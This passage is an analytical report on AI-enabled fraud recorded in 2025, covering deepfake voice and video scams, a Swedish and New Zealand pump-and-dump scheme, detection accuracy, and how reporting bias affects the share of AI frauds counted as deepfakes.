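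New Zealand had a very similar scam in the same year, and the Financial Markets Authority's *Pump and dump scam nets Kiwi investors* (2025) explains how it worked. The regulator considered it part of a global network. It went like this:

1. A Facebook or Instagram advertisement with a false business leader invites people to join an investment chat group, for example on WhatsApp.
2. The group seems to have dozens of members, but most are automated accounts that the scammers control.
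3. An "investment mentor" in the group may start by recommending a large company, such as Nvidia or Tesla, to build trust.
4. The mentor moves on to a small company and guides people through the purchase in private messages.
5. Over weeks or months, the victims' purchases push up the share price. The scammers sell, and the price falls.
6. The scammers may then offer false compensation in order to collect identity documents and further fees.

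Group-IB, a computer security company, tracked the price of one such share on the US exchange NASDAQ. On 6 November 2025 the organizers told victims to buy at $24.79 and promised a rise to $29.00. The price peaked at $27.87, about 12% above the purchase price, and then fell to $14.27. Victims who bought at $24.79 and held their shares through the fall lost 42%. If the Swedish shares fell equally far, an average loss of 100,000 kronor would imply an average investment of about 236,000 kronor.

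This differs from the editors' usual pattern because the victims don't send money to the scammers. In New Zealand they bought real shares through reputable trading platforms, and the scammers profited by selling in the same market. A bank that looks for payments to suspicious accounts would find little, since its customer has only moved money to an ordinary broker. Victims may also take longer to realize they have been cheated, because investors also lose money on small companies when there is no fraud.

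The date of this entry is also approximate. The fraud ran throughout 2025, and the editors chose 24 October, the date of the earliest Swedish report they had found. The 500 million kronor figure was already in the news then, so it probably excludes losses from the last part of the year. Staunstrup (2026), in *Finfluencers, AI-bedrägerier och 500 miljoner försvunna*, still gave the same amount for Swedish losses to social media fraud in 2025.

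In November 2026, Karlgren (2026) reported in *Investeringsbedrägerier* that the Financial Supervisory Authority had since decided to examine investment fraud. An earlier check had put Swedes' losses at 1.5 billion kronor, three times the figure in the database entry, presumably because the check covered more kinds of investment fraud or a longer period.

### Two executives on a video call

Scammers also target companies, usually by posing as a senior manager who needs an urgent payment. In Incident 1246, the large Norwegian bank DNB reported that scammers set up a Microsoft Teams meeting and used live deepfakes of its chief executive and chief financial officer. They asked for a transfer of several million dollars, but the bank recognized the attempt and stopped it before losing any money. Atherton took the case as evidence that scammers can now fake several people at once in a live meeting.

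The €95 million Italian bank fraud took place in 2026, too late for Cybernews's count, and used simpler methods. Gullström (2026), in *AI-klonad röst fick banken att skicka 95 miljoner euro*, reported that the fraudsters used a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive and a phone call from a supposed lawyer with a cloned voice. The head of the bank has since left. A video meeting gives employees more to look at and question than a message and a call, but two cases are too few to show whether that affected the outcomes.

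### AI fraud without a deepfake

Nobody has published a list of the 25 fraud cases that Cybernews classed as having no deepfake, but the database has some likely candidates.

The clearest case is Incident 1275, from November 2025. Scammers posed as Australian government services in a large welfare scam and purportedly used AI to improve their phishing messages, which imitate a trusted organization to get passwords, personal details or payments. A language model can write many versions of such messages in fluent English. The scammers were impersonating an institution, so they didn't need to copy anyone's face or voice.

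AI can also aid fraud without producing the deceptive material. Incident 1268, also from November 2025, is about Meta's automated systems for placing and targeting advertisements, which reportedly enabled fraud on a large scale. Those systems choose who sees an advertisement, whether a person or a program made it. Cybernews could have classed this incident as fraud because fraud resulted, or left it out because Meta's systems didn't deceive anyone themselves.

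Incident 1323 is another borderline case. In December 2025, the Congress party in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh alleged that somebody had submitted AI-generated images for a national water award. If true, the images were false evidence. Cybernews might have counted the case as fraud, though no victim sent any money.

A scam in St. Petersburg, Florida, shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a deepfake. It isn't among the known 2025 entries. Caplin News' *Scammers use AI photo of missing dog* reports that Michelle and Dennis Morida had posted online about their missing puppy. A caller claiming to be from the police told them that a car had hit the dog, and sent a picture of it in a vet's office with a woman in scrubs behind it. The couple paid $1,900 for emergency surgery.

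The script is close to the one scammers used on Brightwell, with an accident, a false official and an urgent bill. But the AI imitated a dog, not a person, so under a strict definition this fraud would not involve a deepfake, though it would if any realistic AI picture counts, perhaps because of the woman in scrubs.

### What the scammers needed AI for

The five main deepfake cases differ widely in length and cost:

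| Case | Victim | Medium | Length of contact | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False daughter (1217) | Recently retired woman | Phone calls | Less than a day | $15,000 |
| False Momoa (1285) | Widow | Messages and a picture, and videos in press accounts | Weeks | Over £500,000 (about $660,000) |
| False Musk (1306) | Man of 69 and his wife | Facebook, WhatsApp and personal videos | Hundreds of messages | Nearly $45,000 |
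| Swedish share scam (1256) | At least 5,000 savers | Social media advertisements | Probably weeks or months | About 500 million kronor ($52.5 million) |
| False DNB executives (1246) | Bank | Live video meeting | One known meeting | None |

The Swedish scam took more than 70 times as much as the three scams on individuals combined because it reached thousands of people. Its average loss per person, $10,500, was the lowest of the four. In the other three, the loss seems to have depended on how much the victim could raise. Brightwell had savings, Hendricks had bank accounts and credit cards, and the widow had a house to sell.

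AI played at most a small part in the call to Brightwell. It could have produced the crying and the daughter's few sentences about the crash. Other people then played the lawyer, the driver and the later caller. For years, scammers made the same kind of call with an actor who sobbed and let the frightened relative supply the name. A cloned voice makes the call more convincing, especially to a parent who knows the real voice well, but the scam can work without one.

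The widow's scammer needed AI least. The police described the whole scam, from the first message to the sale of the house, without mentioning AI. If there were videos, they may have persuaded her sooner or kept her from doubting him, but celebrity romance scams have often succeeded with stolen photographs and patient letter-writing.

The Swedish scammers needed a trusted person's name to get people into the chat groups, and a photograph of that person can be enough. Nordea has described how celebrity investment advertisements used still pictures before scammers refined the method with deepfake video. AI probably made the advertisements more convincing and made it cheaper to produce different versions. The victims' own purchases raised the share price, and the tips in the chat group would have worked the same way without AI.

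AI was more useful in the Hendricks scam. Anyone can edit real footage of Musk into an advertisement, but showing him greeting "Mr. George" and answering Hendricks's doubts required a fake video. A scammer could once have personalized messages this way only in writing. The security specialist Kieran Human told ClickOrlando that such a video can be made in minutes from a clip of 30 to 60 seconds. That is so little work that it is worth making one for a single victim who has already paid $7,500.

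The DNB scammers could hardly have tried their plan without AI. They would have needed two actors who could pass for the chief executive and the chief financial officer on camera, and employees often know what their chief executive looks and sounds like. Without live deepfakes, the scammers would have had to use email, messages or a phone call instead.

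## How do we know that a deepfake was used?

The main evidence that scammers used AI to deceive Sharon Brightwell is that she recognized the crying voice on the phone as her daughter's. George Hendricks had better evidence, a video in which Elon Musk seemed to greet him by name. Both cases could carry equal weight in Cybernews's count of 107 incidents, even though a saved video is much easier to check than a memory of a phone call.

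### How voice clones and face swaps are made

A program that generates speech first learns from recordings of many speakers. It predicts how a passage should sound, compares the prediction with the real recording, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. After many repetitions, it can reproduce pronunciation, pauses and the differences between voices. *When voices can be cloned* cites a system that learned from 44,000 hours of audio.

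A voice-cloning program converts a sample of a voice into numbers that capture features such as pitch, timbre and accent. It then combines those numbers with new text to generate speech that the person never recorded. A short sample can be enough because the program already has a general model of speech, and the sample only has to supply what is particular to that voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used about four minutes of speech per person, which is an amount that many people have posted online.

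A related technique, voice conversion, changes the sound of a speaker's voice but keeps the words. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfake technology* page lists a Taiwanese romance scam ring that allegedly used AI voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Such software can disguise a caller without cloning any real person's voice.

To swap faces, a program learns from many images to separate a person's identity from the pose, expression and lighting in each picture. It then goes through a video frame by frame, replacing the person's identity with someone else's while keeping the movements and expressions. Politicians and celebrities are easy targets because so much footage shows their faces from different angles. Other programs keep the face but change its expressions, or replace the sound.

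*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that many fake images come from a pair of competing programs. One generates images, the other tries to tell them from real photographs, and both improve as a result. Such a system can generate a face that belongs to no real person, which would suit a romance scammer who isn't posing as a celebrity.

### What evidence the entries contain

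One adequate source is enough for an entry, but Atherton and McGregor prefer a primary document, such as a court filing or an official investigation, or failing that, an independent news report. They accept a social media post if it is the only direct evidence. They also warn that the output of detection software may not be enough to state as fact that AI generated something. The AI Incident Database wrote in an earlier explanation of the rules that most decisions depend on whether someone alleges that an event meets the criteria.

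An entry's title gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence is. If a court or regulator has formally found a violation, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to state the finding directly, without a word such as "reportedly" or "purportedly". Among the entries that Atherton listed for November 2025 to January 2026, 19 appear to be frauds from 2025 with a purported deepfake: 14 investment offers, three health product scams and two romance scams. All 19 titles include a hedge like "reportedly", which suggests that the editors had no official finding to cite. It doesn't mean that they doubted the stories, because they hedge by habit.

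The AI Incident Database entry on Brightwell's case describes scammers who "are reportedly said to have used" a voice clone. The entry's only source, the WFLA report, presents the cloned audio as fact. The entry includes no recording of the call and no analysis of the voice. A count omits hedges such as "reportedly" and "said to have", because a researcher either labels an incident as a deepfake or doesn't.

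The five reports in the entry on the widow and the false Jason Momoa are not all independent. Two of them, from cryptocurrency news sites, open with identical text in the AI Incident Database excerpts. The local newspaper's headline and opening lines don't mention AI, while The Sun and the International Business Times put AI in their headlines. Since the police warning described only messages and a picture, the case for a deepfake depends on where the press got its account of the videos.

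Sometimes an entry calls the use of AI alleged in one place and states it as fact in another. In February 2025, Linda Roan of Colorado got a call from a sobbing young woman and wired $2,000 to Mexico to free her daughter from supposed kidnappers. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1008* says that the scammers "allegedly" used an AI-generated voice, but the description states as fact that they used generative AI. The police could not trace the callers, so investigators had no suspects to question or equipment to examine.

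Reporters can also treat evidence that AI could have been used as evidence that it was. *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Leib, 2026) described a very similar call to Deborah Del Mastro in San Francisco, who paid $5,400. Police were still investigating. To support the suspicion of AI, the article quoted an expert who said scammers can clone a voice from a few seconds of sound. That makes a clone possible, but it is equally true of calls in which scammers didn't use one. In another entry, the AI Incident Database cites a company's advisory that voice cloning "may have been involved" in scams on older people.

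Stronger evidence could take several forms, though each leaves something open:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it may leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A saved recording or video | What the victim heard or saw | Whether AI produced it |
| Forensic analysis | Signs of generation or editing | How likely the analyst is to be wrong |
| Seized equipment or accounts | That the scammers had the software and samples of the person | Whether they used them on this victim |
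| A confession | How the scammers carried out the fraud | Whether the account is true and covers other victims |

Nobody has published a count of how many fraud entries cite a forensic finding, seized equipment or a confession. The entries on Brightwell, Roan and the widow cite none of these. An older case, Incident 634, has somewhat stronger evidence because Hong Kong police attributed the engineering firm Arup's loss of $25 million to a deepfake video call. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* treats uncertainty in incident reports as unavoidable.

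### Could it have been an actor?

The caller to Brightwell could have been a sobbing actor, as in older versions of the scam. The phone line would have made an imitation harder to detect, because a traditional call carries only sounds between about 300 and 3,400 hertz and loses some of the detail that distinguishes one voice from another. Crying also changes a voice, and a parent who has just heard about a crash has little reason to listen critically.

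Two experiments measured how often people mistake one real stranger for another. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings of public figures to 1,290 listeners and collected 124,876 judgments of whether the speakers were the same person. Barrington and colleagues asked 304 listeners a similar question about recordings of ordinary Americans.

| Pair of recordings | "Same person" in Tang and Groh | Median "same person" rate in Barrington and colleagues |
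| --- | --- | --- |
| Two real recordings of one person | 69% | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 59% | 83% |
| Real recordings of two similar people | 26% | 11% |

Tang and Groh took recordings from different interviews and podcasts, which probably explains why their listeners often failed to match two real recordings of the same person. A daughter sobbing on a bad line would sound even more different from usual.

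Brightwell's recognition of the voice is some evidence for a clone, and these figures allow a rough estimate of how much. In Tang and Groh's data, listeners accepted a clone 2.3 times as often as another real person (59% against 26%). In Barrington and colleagues' data, the ratio is about 7.5. If half of all false-daughter calls used clones and the other half used actors, a victim's statement that the voice was her daughter's would raise the probability of a clone from 50% to between 69% and 88%. If only one call in ten used a clone, the same statement would raise the probability from 10% to between 20% and 45%, so an actor would still be more likely.

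Nobody knows the true starting figure. An actor can call hundreds of families without preparation, while someone who clones voices needs a sample for each target, so actors may make many more of the calls. The studies may understate how well a mother knows her daughter's voice. In about 78% of the judgments in Tang and Groh's study, the listener did not identify the speaker, and earlier research they cite found that familiarity reduces mistakes. The studies may also overstate it, because the listeners were not frightened and no caller had told them whose voice to expect.

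A scam video can be made without a deepfake. A scammer can cut genuine footage so that it seems to support an investment, or put a human impersonator's voice over it. Incident 983, a failed scam that imitated the chief executive of the advertising company WPP, reportedly combined YouTube footage with a cloned voice, so only the voice would have needed AI.

### How well people recognize fakes

A victim or reporter may simply assume that AI was involved, and people are poor judges of this. In a second experiment, Barrington and colleagues asked 300 listeners whether single voices were real or AI-generated. Lavan and colleagues ran similar tests with 50 listeners each, using 40 real voices and 40 clones of them. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed still faces to 2,203 students and ten-second videos to 1,901. The error rates run in both directions:

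| Test | Real material judged fake | Fake material judged fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voices, Barrington and colleagues | 33% | 61% |
| Voices, Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 38% | 42% |
| Voices, Lavan and colleagues, with other AI voices added | 28% | 30% |
| Still faces, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 33% | 31% |
| Videos, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 25% | 50% |

People's opinion that something is fake is useful only if they hold it much more often about fakes than about real material. They called the fake still faces fake slightly less often than the real ones, so their opinions didn't help identify fakes. They called the fake videos fake twice as often as the real ones. If half the videos in a group were fake, a viewer who called one fake would be right two times out of three.

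The people in these tests also knew that some of the material was fake, and what else they heard affected their judgment. Lavan and colleagues' listeners called the same real recordings human 81% of the time when the test also included generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when it included voice clones instead. Someone who has just read about voice cloning may likewise be too quick to mistake a human caller for AI.

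*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham et al., 2026) is the smallest test but the closest to a scam call. In it, 22 people listened to 16 clips of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams, half with AI voices and half with human ones. Participants were right only 37.5% of the time. Most of them labeled 75% of the AI clips human and 62.5% of the human clips AI. The study used only two human speakers and two generic AI voices, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger one. Still, it matters here that listeners so often mistook human voices for AI, because a victim who says afterward that "it was AI" may have heard a human actor.

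*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make the listeners better at identifying it. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, so a fake voice may be easier to detect in a long romance scam than in a brief, tearful call.

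### How well software recognizes them

Detection software looks for traces that AI generation leaves in sound or images. Phone networks and social media platforms compress both, which removes some of those traces and adds new distortions.

In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) measured how compression affects a detector's "equal error rate", which is its error rate when it is set to miss the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real speech. One detector's rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% on audio compressed in a way it had not encountered in training. At the higher rate, if investigators had recordings of 50 cloned voices and 50 actors, the detector would flag about 38 of the clones and wrongly flag about 12 of the actors. This detector was fairly simple. Neural networks can be more accurate, but compression is a problem for them too.

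The type of compression affects whether a detector more often mistakes real speech for fake or fake speech for real. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found more errors at lower data rates, and two of the compression methods mainly made real speech harder to recognize. Investigators who used a detector on such audio would tend to overcount deepfakes. In *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), standard sound measurements of real and fake samples overlapped heavily under the worst simulated call conditions, though the paper's own method separated them better.

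Good tests on phone audio are only now appearing. The testing company Podonos has prepared 4,524 clips in versions that imitate landline, mobile and internet calls. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one vendor's detector, Podonos had not yet published results for the phone versions.

Detectors of fake images and videos also do much worse outside the laboratory. Researchers often measure them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item. Guessing scores 50%. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes a detector that scored around 99% on controlled test sets and 80–81% on fakes from the internet. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested scored above 60% on a set of more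 than 500,000 fake images, and that ordinary image compression could significantly lower the scores.

The most relevant test for fraud is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), because its material had circulated online. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. The AUC of freely available detectors was 50% lower for video and 48% lower for audio than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts, and none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). Some of the gap between free and commercial detectors comes from how people set up the free ones. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted a free detector, which then reached 81% accuracy on the images, compared with 82% for the best commercial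 detector.

Deepfake detectors can also be much less accurate on video than on images. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' tests, the best image detector was right 97% of the time. The better of two video detectors was right 49% of the time and flagged 86% of the real videos as fake. An investigator who relied on that video detector would confirm most suspicions of a deepfake, whether or not they were correct.

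### Why most of the cases are probably real deepfakes

These doubts apply most strongly to phone calls, which seem to be a minority of the fraud entries. Judging by their titles, none of the 19 deepfake frauds in Atherton's list was carried out only by phone. Nearly all involved advertisements or videos, which a victim, journalist or investigator can save and examine.

An examiner can check a saved video without relying on a detector. The person in it can deny having made it, and a search may turn up the original footage. If the original shows the same suit, background and gestures but different words, somebody has altered the video. A human impersonator could have supplied the new voice, but it would be hard to match the lips to the new words convincingly without AI. The content can also be evidence, as with Musk's personal greeting to Hendricks.

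Outside investigators have examined some of the advertisements. In October 2025 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, identified purported deepfake ads on Facebook that imitated Donald Trump, Elizabeth Warren and other public figures and falsely promised $5,000 government rebates. Researchers could compare many examples from such a campaign.

Police have also made arrests, including the nine suspects in the €700 million cryptocurrency case. An arrest gives investigators access to computers, accounts and people who know how the fraud worked, but it doesn't prove that a particular video was a deepfake. The reported seizures in the cryptocurrency case were luxury goods and money. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented, though systematic data on how common and severe it is remain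 limited.

### How far the 107 could move

If only formally established deepfakes counted, far fewer than 107 cases would remain. None of the 19 titles suggests an official finding. If those 19 were a random sample of the 107, probably no more than about 16 of the 107 would have an official finding, but they aren't, so this is only a rough guide. This standard would also remove many of the 25 fraud cases without deepfakes, because it is just as hard to prove that AI wrote a phishing message. The percentage could then go up or down, and it would mostly reflect which cases the authorities had investigated.

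A more useful standard would keep the advertisements and videos and remove the cases that rest only on a voice heard on the phone. Nobody has published how many of the 107 deepfake cases are of this kind. Removing them would also reduce the total of 132, because a phone scam by a human actor is not AI fraud. If a fifth of the 107 were removed, 86 of 111 cases would remain, or 77%. If a third were removed, it would be 71 of 96, or 74%. The share would fall below half only if at least 83 of the 107 were removed. The earlier figure of 42 was lower because it assumed that the corrected cases would still count as AI fraud.

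The number of deepfake cases could also grow, because people miss some deepfakes. Viewers in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study failed to identify half of the fake videos. If ten of the 25 other fraud cases included a deepfake that nobody noticed, the share would rise to 117 of 132, or 89%. Some frauds with convincing deepfakes may never have entered the database, because no one suspected AI. Adding 30 of those to the original count instead would make the share 137 of 162, or 85%. Under these assumptions, the corrected deepfake share of the database's AI fraud cases would be between about 74% and 89%.

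## Does the figure show that most AI fraud uses deepfakes?

It doesn't. Even if every label in Cybernews's count were right, 81% would only be the deepfake share of the AI frauds that reached one database. Newspapers write about cloned celebrities who sell fake investments, but hardly anyone writes about a phishing email written by a chatbot, and the person who opens it usually doesn't know that AI was involved. If such emails cause many frauds but few database entries, deepfakes make up a smaller share of AI fraud than of the database.

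### What goes into a count

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a count of incidents combines three factors: how often harm occurs per exposure (for example, per person who sees a scam), how many people or uses are exposed, and reporting propensity, which is the chance that somebody notices an event, the press covers it and it enters the database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) use the same three factors in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The two papers share three authors, so their agreement is not independent support.

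Some invented numbers show how the factors combine:

| | Deepfake scams | AI-written phishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People exposed | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that an exposed person loses money | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| Frauds | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a fraud enters the database | 1 in 10 | 1 in 80 |
| Entries | 100 | 25 |

Here deepfakes account for 80% of the entries but only a third of the frauds. A deepfake scam is five times as likely to defraud each person it reaches, but phishing reaches ten times as many people and so causes twice as many frauds. A reader could not work this out from the bottom row alone.

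Researchers can separate the factors, at least roughly, for self-driving cars, because US companies have to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

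Fraud has no equivalent of miles driven. Scammers don't disclose how many people they contact, and most failed attempts leave no public trace.

### How a fraud becomes an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six stages, and an event that fails at any of them never appears. The table applies their stages to two typical frauds:

| Stage | Advertisement with a cloned celebrity | Phishing email from a chatbot |
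| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone can detect the harm | The victim's money disappears, and the celebrity may complain | The victim may not connect a later theft with the email |
| Someone recognizes AI's part in it | The celebrity can deny having made the video | The text looks like any other email |
| A record survives | Other people can save copies of the advertisement | The victim may delete the email |
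| The record reaches someone who reports it | A famous name interests journalists | The victim may tell only the bank |
| The database picks up the report | A contributor reads the article and submits it | There is usually no article |
| The report fits the database's rules | It describes a specific event and an AI system | An editor may doubt that AI made much difference |

The email probably goes uncounted most often because nobody recognizes that AI wrote it. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a small pilot study, participants could not tell better than chance whether GPT-4 or a person had written a phishing text message, and they found GPT-4's messages comparable to those of student authors. Software could detect patterns that separated the two sets of messages, but few fraud victims would think to run such a test.

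A much larger study suggests how much AI-written fraud goes unnoticed. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, an email security company, to study unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that they trained software to recognize AI-written emails and treated emails from before ChatGPT's release as human-written. Columbia University conservatively estimates that by April 2025, language models had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise attacks. In a business email compromise, a scammer poses by email as someone like a manager or a supplier to redirect a payment.

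Those percentages cover a huge number of messages but almost no recorded incidents. Only one of the 108 titles that Atherton listed for November 2025 to January 2026 mentions phishing. The OECD's monitor records the whole finding as one event, titled *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025). A single fake video of a Greek minister also counts as one entry.

The email study doesn't provide a better number to replace the 81%. A lot of spam is unwanted advertising rather than fraud, the data come from a company that sells protection against malicious email, and the software may mistake other changes in writing style since 2022 for signs of AI use.

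It is also debatable whether an email that AI has only polished should count as AI fraud. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors and have not changed their strategies. The AI Incident Database's editors ask whether the harm would have happened in much the same way without AI, and for many polished emails it probably would have. If AI fraud means only fraud in which AI made a difference, most of those emails don't count, and the database's poor coverage of them matters less.

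But AI can also tailor scam emails to each recipient. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers used 7,700 participants' email addresses to look up personal information on the web, and a language model wrote each participant a tailored message. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or a model had written the generic version. The study was an experiment and measured clicks rather than losses from real fraud. Still, a scammer could use the same method without imitating anybody's face or voice, and the victim would have little reason to suspect AI.

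### How far the share could move

Suppose a deepfake fraud is k times as likely to enter the database as any other AI fraud. Cybernews counted 107 deepfake frauds and 25 others, so the odds in the database are 107 to 25, or 4.28 to 1. Dividing by k gives the odds among all AI frauds, recorded or not:

true odds = (107 ÷ 25) ÷ k

To turn odds into a share, divide them by themselves plus one.

| k | True odds | True deepfake share |
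| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8.56 | 90% |
| 1 | 4.28 | 81% |
| 2 | 2.14 | 68% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.21 | 18% |

In the row for k = 5, if the database records one in 100 deepfake frauds, it records one in 500 other AI frauds. Its 107 deepfake entries then represent 10,700 frauds, and its 25 other entries represent 12,500. Deepfakes account for 10,700 of the 23,200 frauds, or 46%.

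Deepfakes are a majority of AI fraud only if k is below 4.28. Small advantages at each of the six stages could push k above that, because reporting biases multiply from one stage to the next, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. If deepfake frauds were 30% more likely than other AI frauds to pass each stage, k would be 1.3 to the sixth power, or about 4.8, and deepfakes would make up 47% of AI fraud.

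Nobody has measured k for fraud, but recording rates for other harms can differ widely. Abraham and colleagues found 75 self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, while California's regulator alone had 793 collision reports, so the database included at most about one collision in ten. For chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 4 million US conversations in 2025 included a response that encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matching entries in the database. Some of those entries cover thousands of conversations, and the 4 million estimate depends on a series of assumptions, but the two recording rates clearly differ by much more than a factor of 20. The difference between two types of fraud is probably smaller, because they are more alike than a car crash and a private conversation.

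k could also be below 1. A victim may mistake a cloned voice for the real person and never mention AI. Romance scam victims may be too embarrassed to tell anyone. Another Elon Musk deepfake is unlikely to make the news, whereas a security company has a commercial reason to publicize the first campaign of a new type of AI-written phishing. At k = 0.5, the true share would be 90%.

The value of k also depends on what counts as one fraud. The Swedish share scam is one entry with at least 5,000 victims. If each victim counts as a separate fraud, and deepfake entries tend to have more victims than other entries, k falls and the true share rises. If each fraudulent message counts, phishing emails would probably far outnumber everything else, unless each showing of a deepfake advertisement counts too.

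The value of k is probably above 1, because a fraud that imitates a known person gives journalists both a story and a reason to mention AI. Nobody knows whether k exceeds 4.28, so the database can't establish that most AI frauds use deepfakes, though that may well be true.

An ordinary margin of error would be misleading here because it covers only random sampling variation and assumes that every fraud was equally likely to be included. If the 132 cases were a random sample of all AI frauds, the usual 95% margin would be about 7 points either way, or 74% to 88%. But if deepfake frauds were just 1.5 times as likely to be counted as other AI frauds (k = 1.5), the true share would be about 74%, the bottom of that range. Collecting ten times as many cases would shrink the margin to about 2 points but would not reduce this bias.

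### How borderline cases move the share

The figure is also uncertain because it depends on judging which entries are fraud and which involve a deepfake. Sorting the 108 titles Atherton listed for November 2025 to January 2026 gives a sense of how large this uncertainty is.

On a plain reading, 26 titles describe someone using AI to deceive people for money. Twenty-five of these mention a deepfake, a cloned voice or an AI impersonation: the 19 from 2025 and six from other years. The Australian welfare phishing campaign (Incident 1275) is the only one that doesn't. That makes the deepfake share 96%. Another 11 decisions could reasonably go the other way, three of them about entries already among the 26:

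| Doubt | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Is it fraud? (no deepfake) | Meta's advertising systems (1268), images submitted for an Indian water award (1323), misleading claims about the accuracy of a medical AI product (1324) |
| Is it fraud? (deepfake) | A Facebook impersonation aimed at the daughter of a Scot in a coma (1287), false identities that lured people to scam compounds in Cambodia (1291), altered footage of a US state senator in a Whirlpool advertisement (1304), the actor Shilpa Shetty's court filing over misuse of her likeness (1321), fake videos of the politician Yanis Varoufakis (1331) |
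| Is it a deepfake? (clearly fraud) | AI voices in the "Phantom Hacker" scheme (1280), a romance scam that cost an investor one bitcoin (1327), AI influencers who sold wellness products (1359) |

The entries in the last row may not imitate any real person, in which case a strict definition of a deepfake would exclude them. Different decisions produce these shares:

| Rule | Deepfake frauds | All frauds | Share |
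| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reading | 25 | 26 | 96% |
| Add the five doubtful frauds with a deepfake | 30 | 31 | 97% |
| Add the three doubtful frauds without one | 25 | 29 | 86% |
| Add all eight | 30 | 34 | 88% |
| Plain reading of fraud, strict definition of deepfake | 22 | 26 | 85% |
| Strict definition of deepfake, plus the three doubtful frauds without one | 22 | 29 | 76% |

An even broader definition of fraud would lower the share further. Including exam cheating at South Korean universities (1270) and a browser extension that reportedly sold users' chatbot conversations (1356) would change the last row to 22 of 31, or 71%. Reading the full entries, which contain more detail than the titles, could settle some of these doubts.

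Deepfakes account for a large majority of the recorded frauds under every defensible counting rule, which supports Cybernews's general result. The exact share depends on the rule, and could be anywhere from the low 70s to the high 90s in percentage terms for the same list of incidents.

Cybernews's 81% is well below the 96% (25 out of 26) that the plain reading gives. If the real rate in this batch were 81%, a result that high would occur only about 3% of the time. Cybernews may have defined fraud more broadly or deepfakes more narrowly, or the frauds from earlier in 2025 may have been more varied.

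### Can a model correct the count?

Abraham and colleagues tried to separate real growth in deepfake harm from growth in attention and in the supply of tools. They used the AI Incident Database's 296 deepfake incidents for March 2017 to September 2025, which had 1,114 reports. The incidents aren't limited to fraud.

They made the correction in steps:

1. They estimated how many recent incidents were still missing. Since 2021 about 98% of deepfake incidents had appeared within four months, so they scaled up only the last four months, by up to five times.
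2. They built an index of exposure from the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight free deepfake programs. Older stars lost half their weight every 24 months, because programs go out of date.
3. They measured media attention by how often people searched Google for "deepfake" each month.
4. They fitted a model that predicts each month's number of incidents from the date, the searches and the exposure index.
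5. They compared the recorded number with the prediction and had an algorithm look for dates when the gap shifted.

The model has this form, where μ is the expected number of incidents in a month, t is time, M is search interest and E is the exposure index:

log μ = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃M + log E

The last term has no coefficient, so if the supply of tools doubles and nothing else changes, the expected number of incidents also doubles. Incidents above the expected number count as excess risk.

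The algorithm found a lasting shift in March 2022, when excess risk rose and stayed up for the remaining 43 months. The raw count didn't surge until 2023, so on this analysis the change came about a year before it was visible in the totals. Abraham and colleagues call the new state "endemic", the public health term for a disease that persists at a steady level. The exact date is less certain than the shift itself. It moved to February 2022 when they reran the analysis with half-lives of 6 and 12 months for the stars, and to September 2021 when they reran it with the original 24 months.

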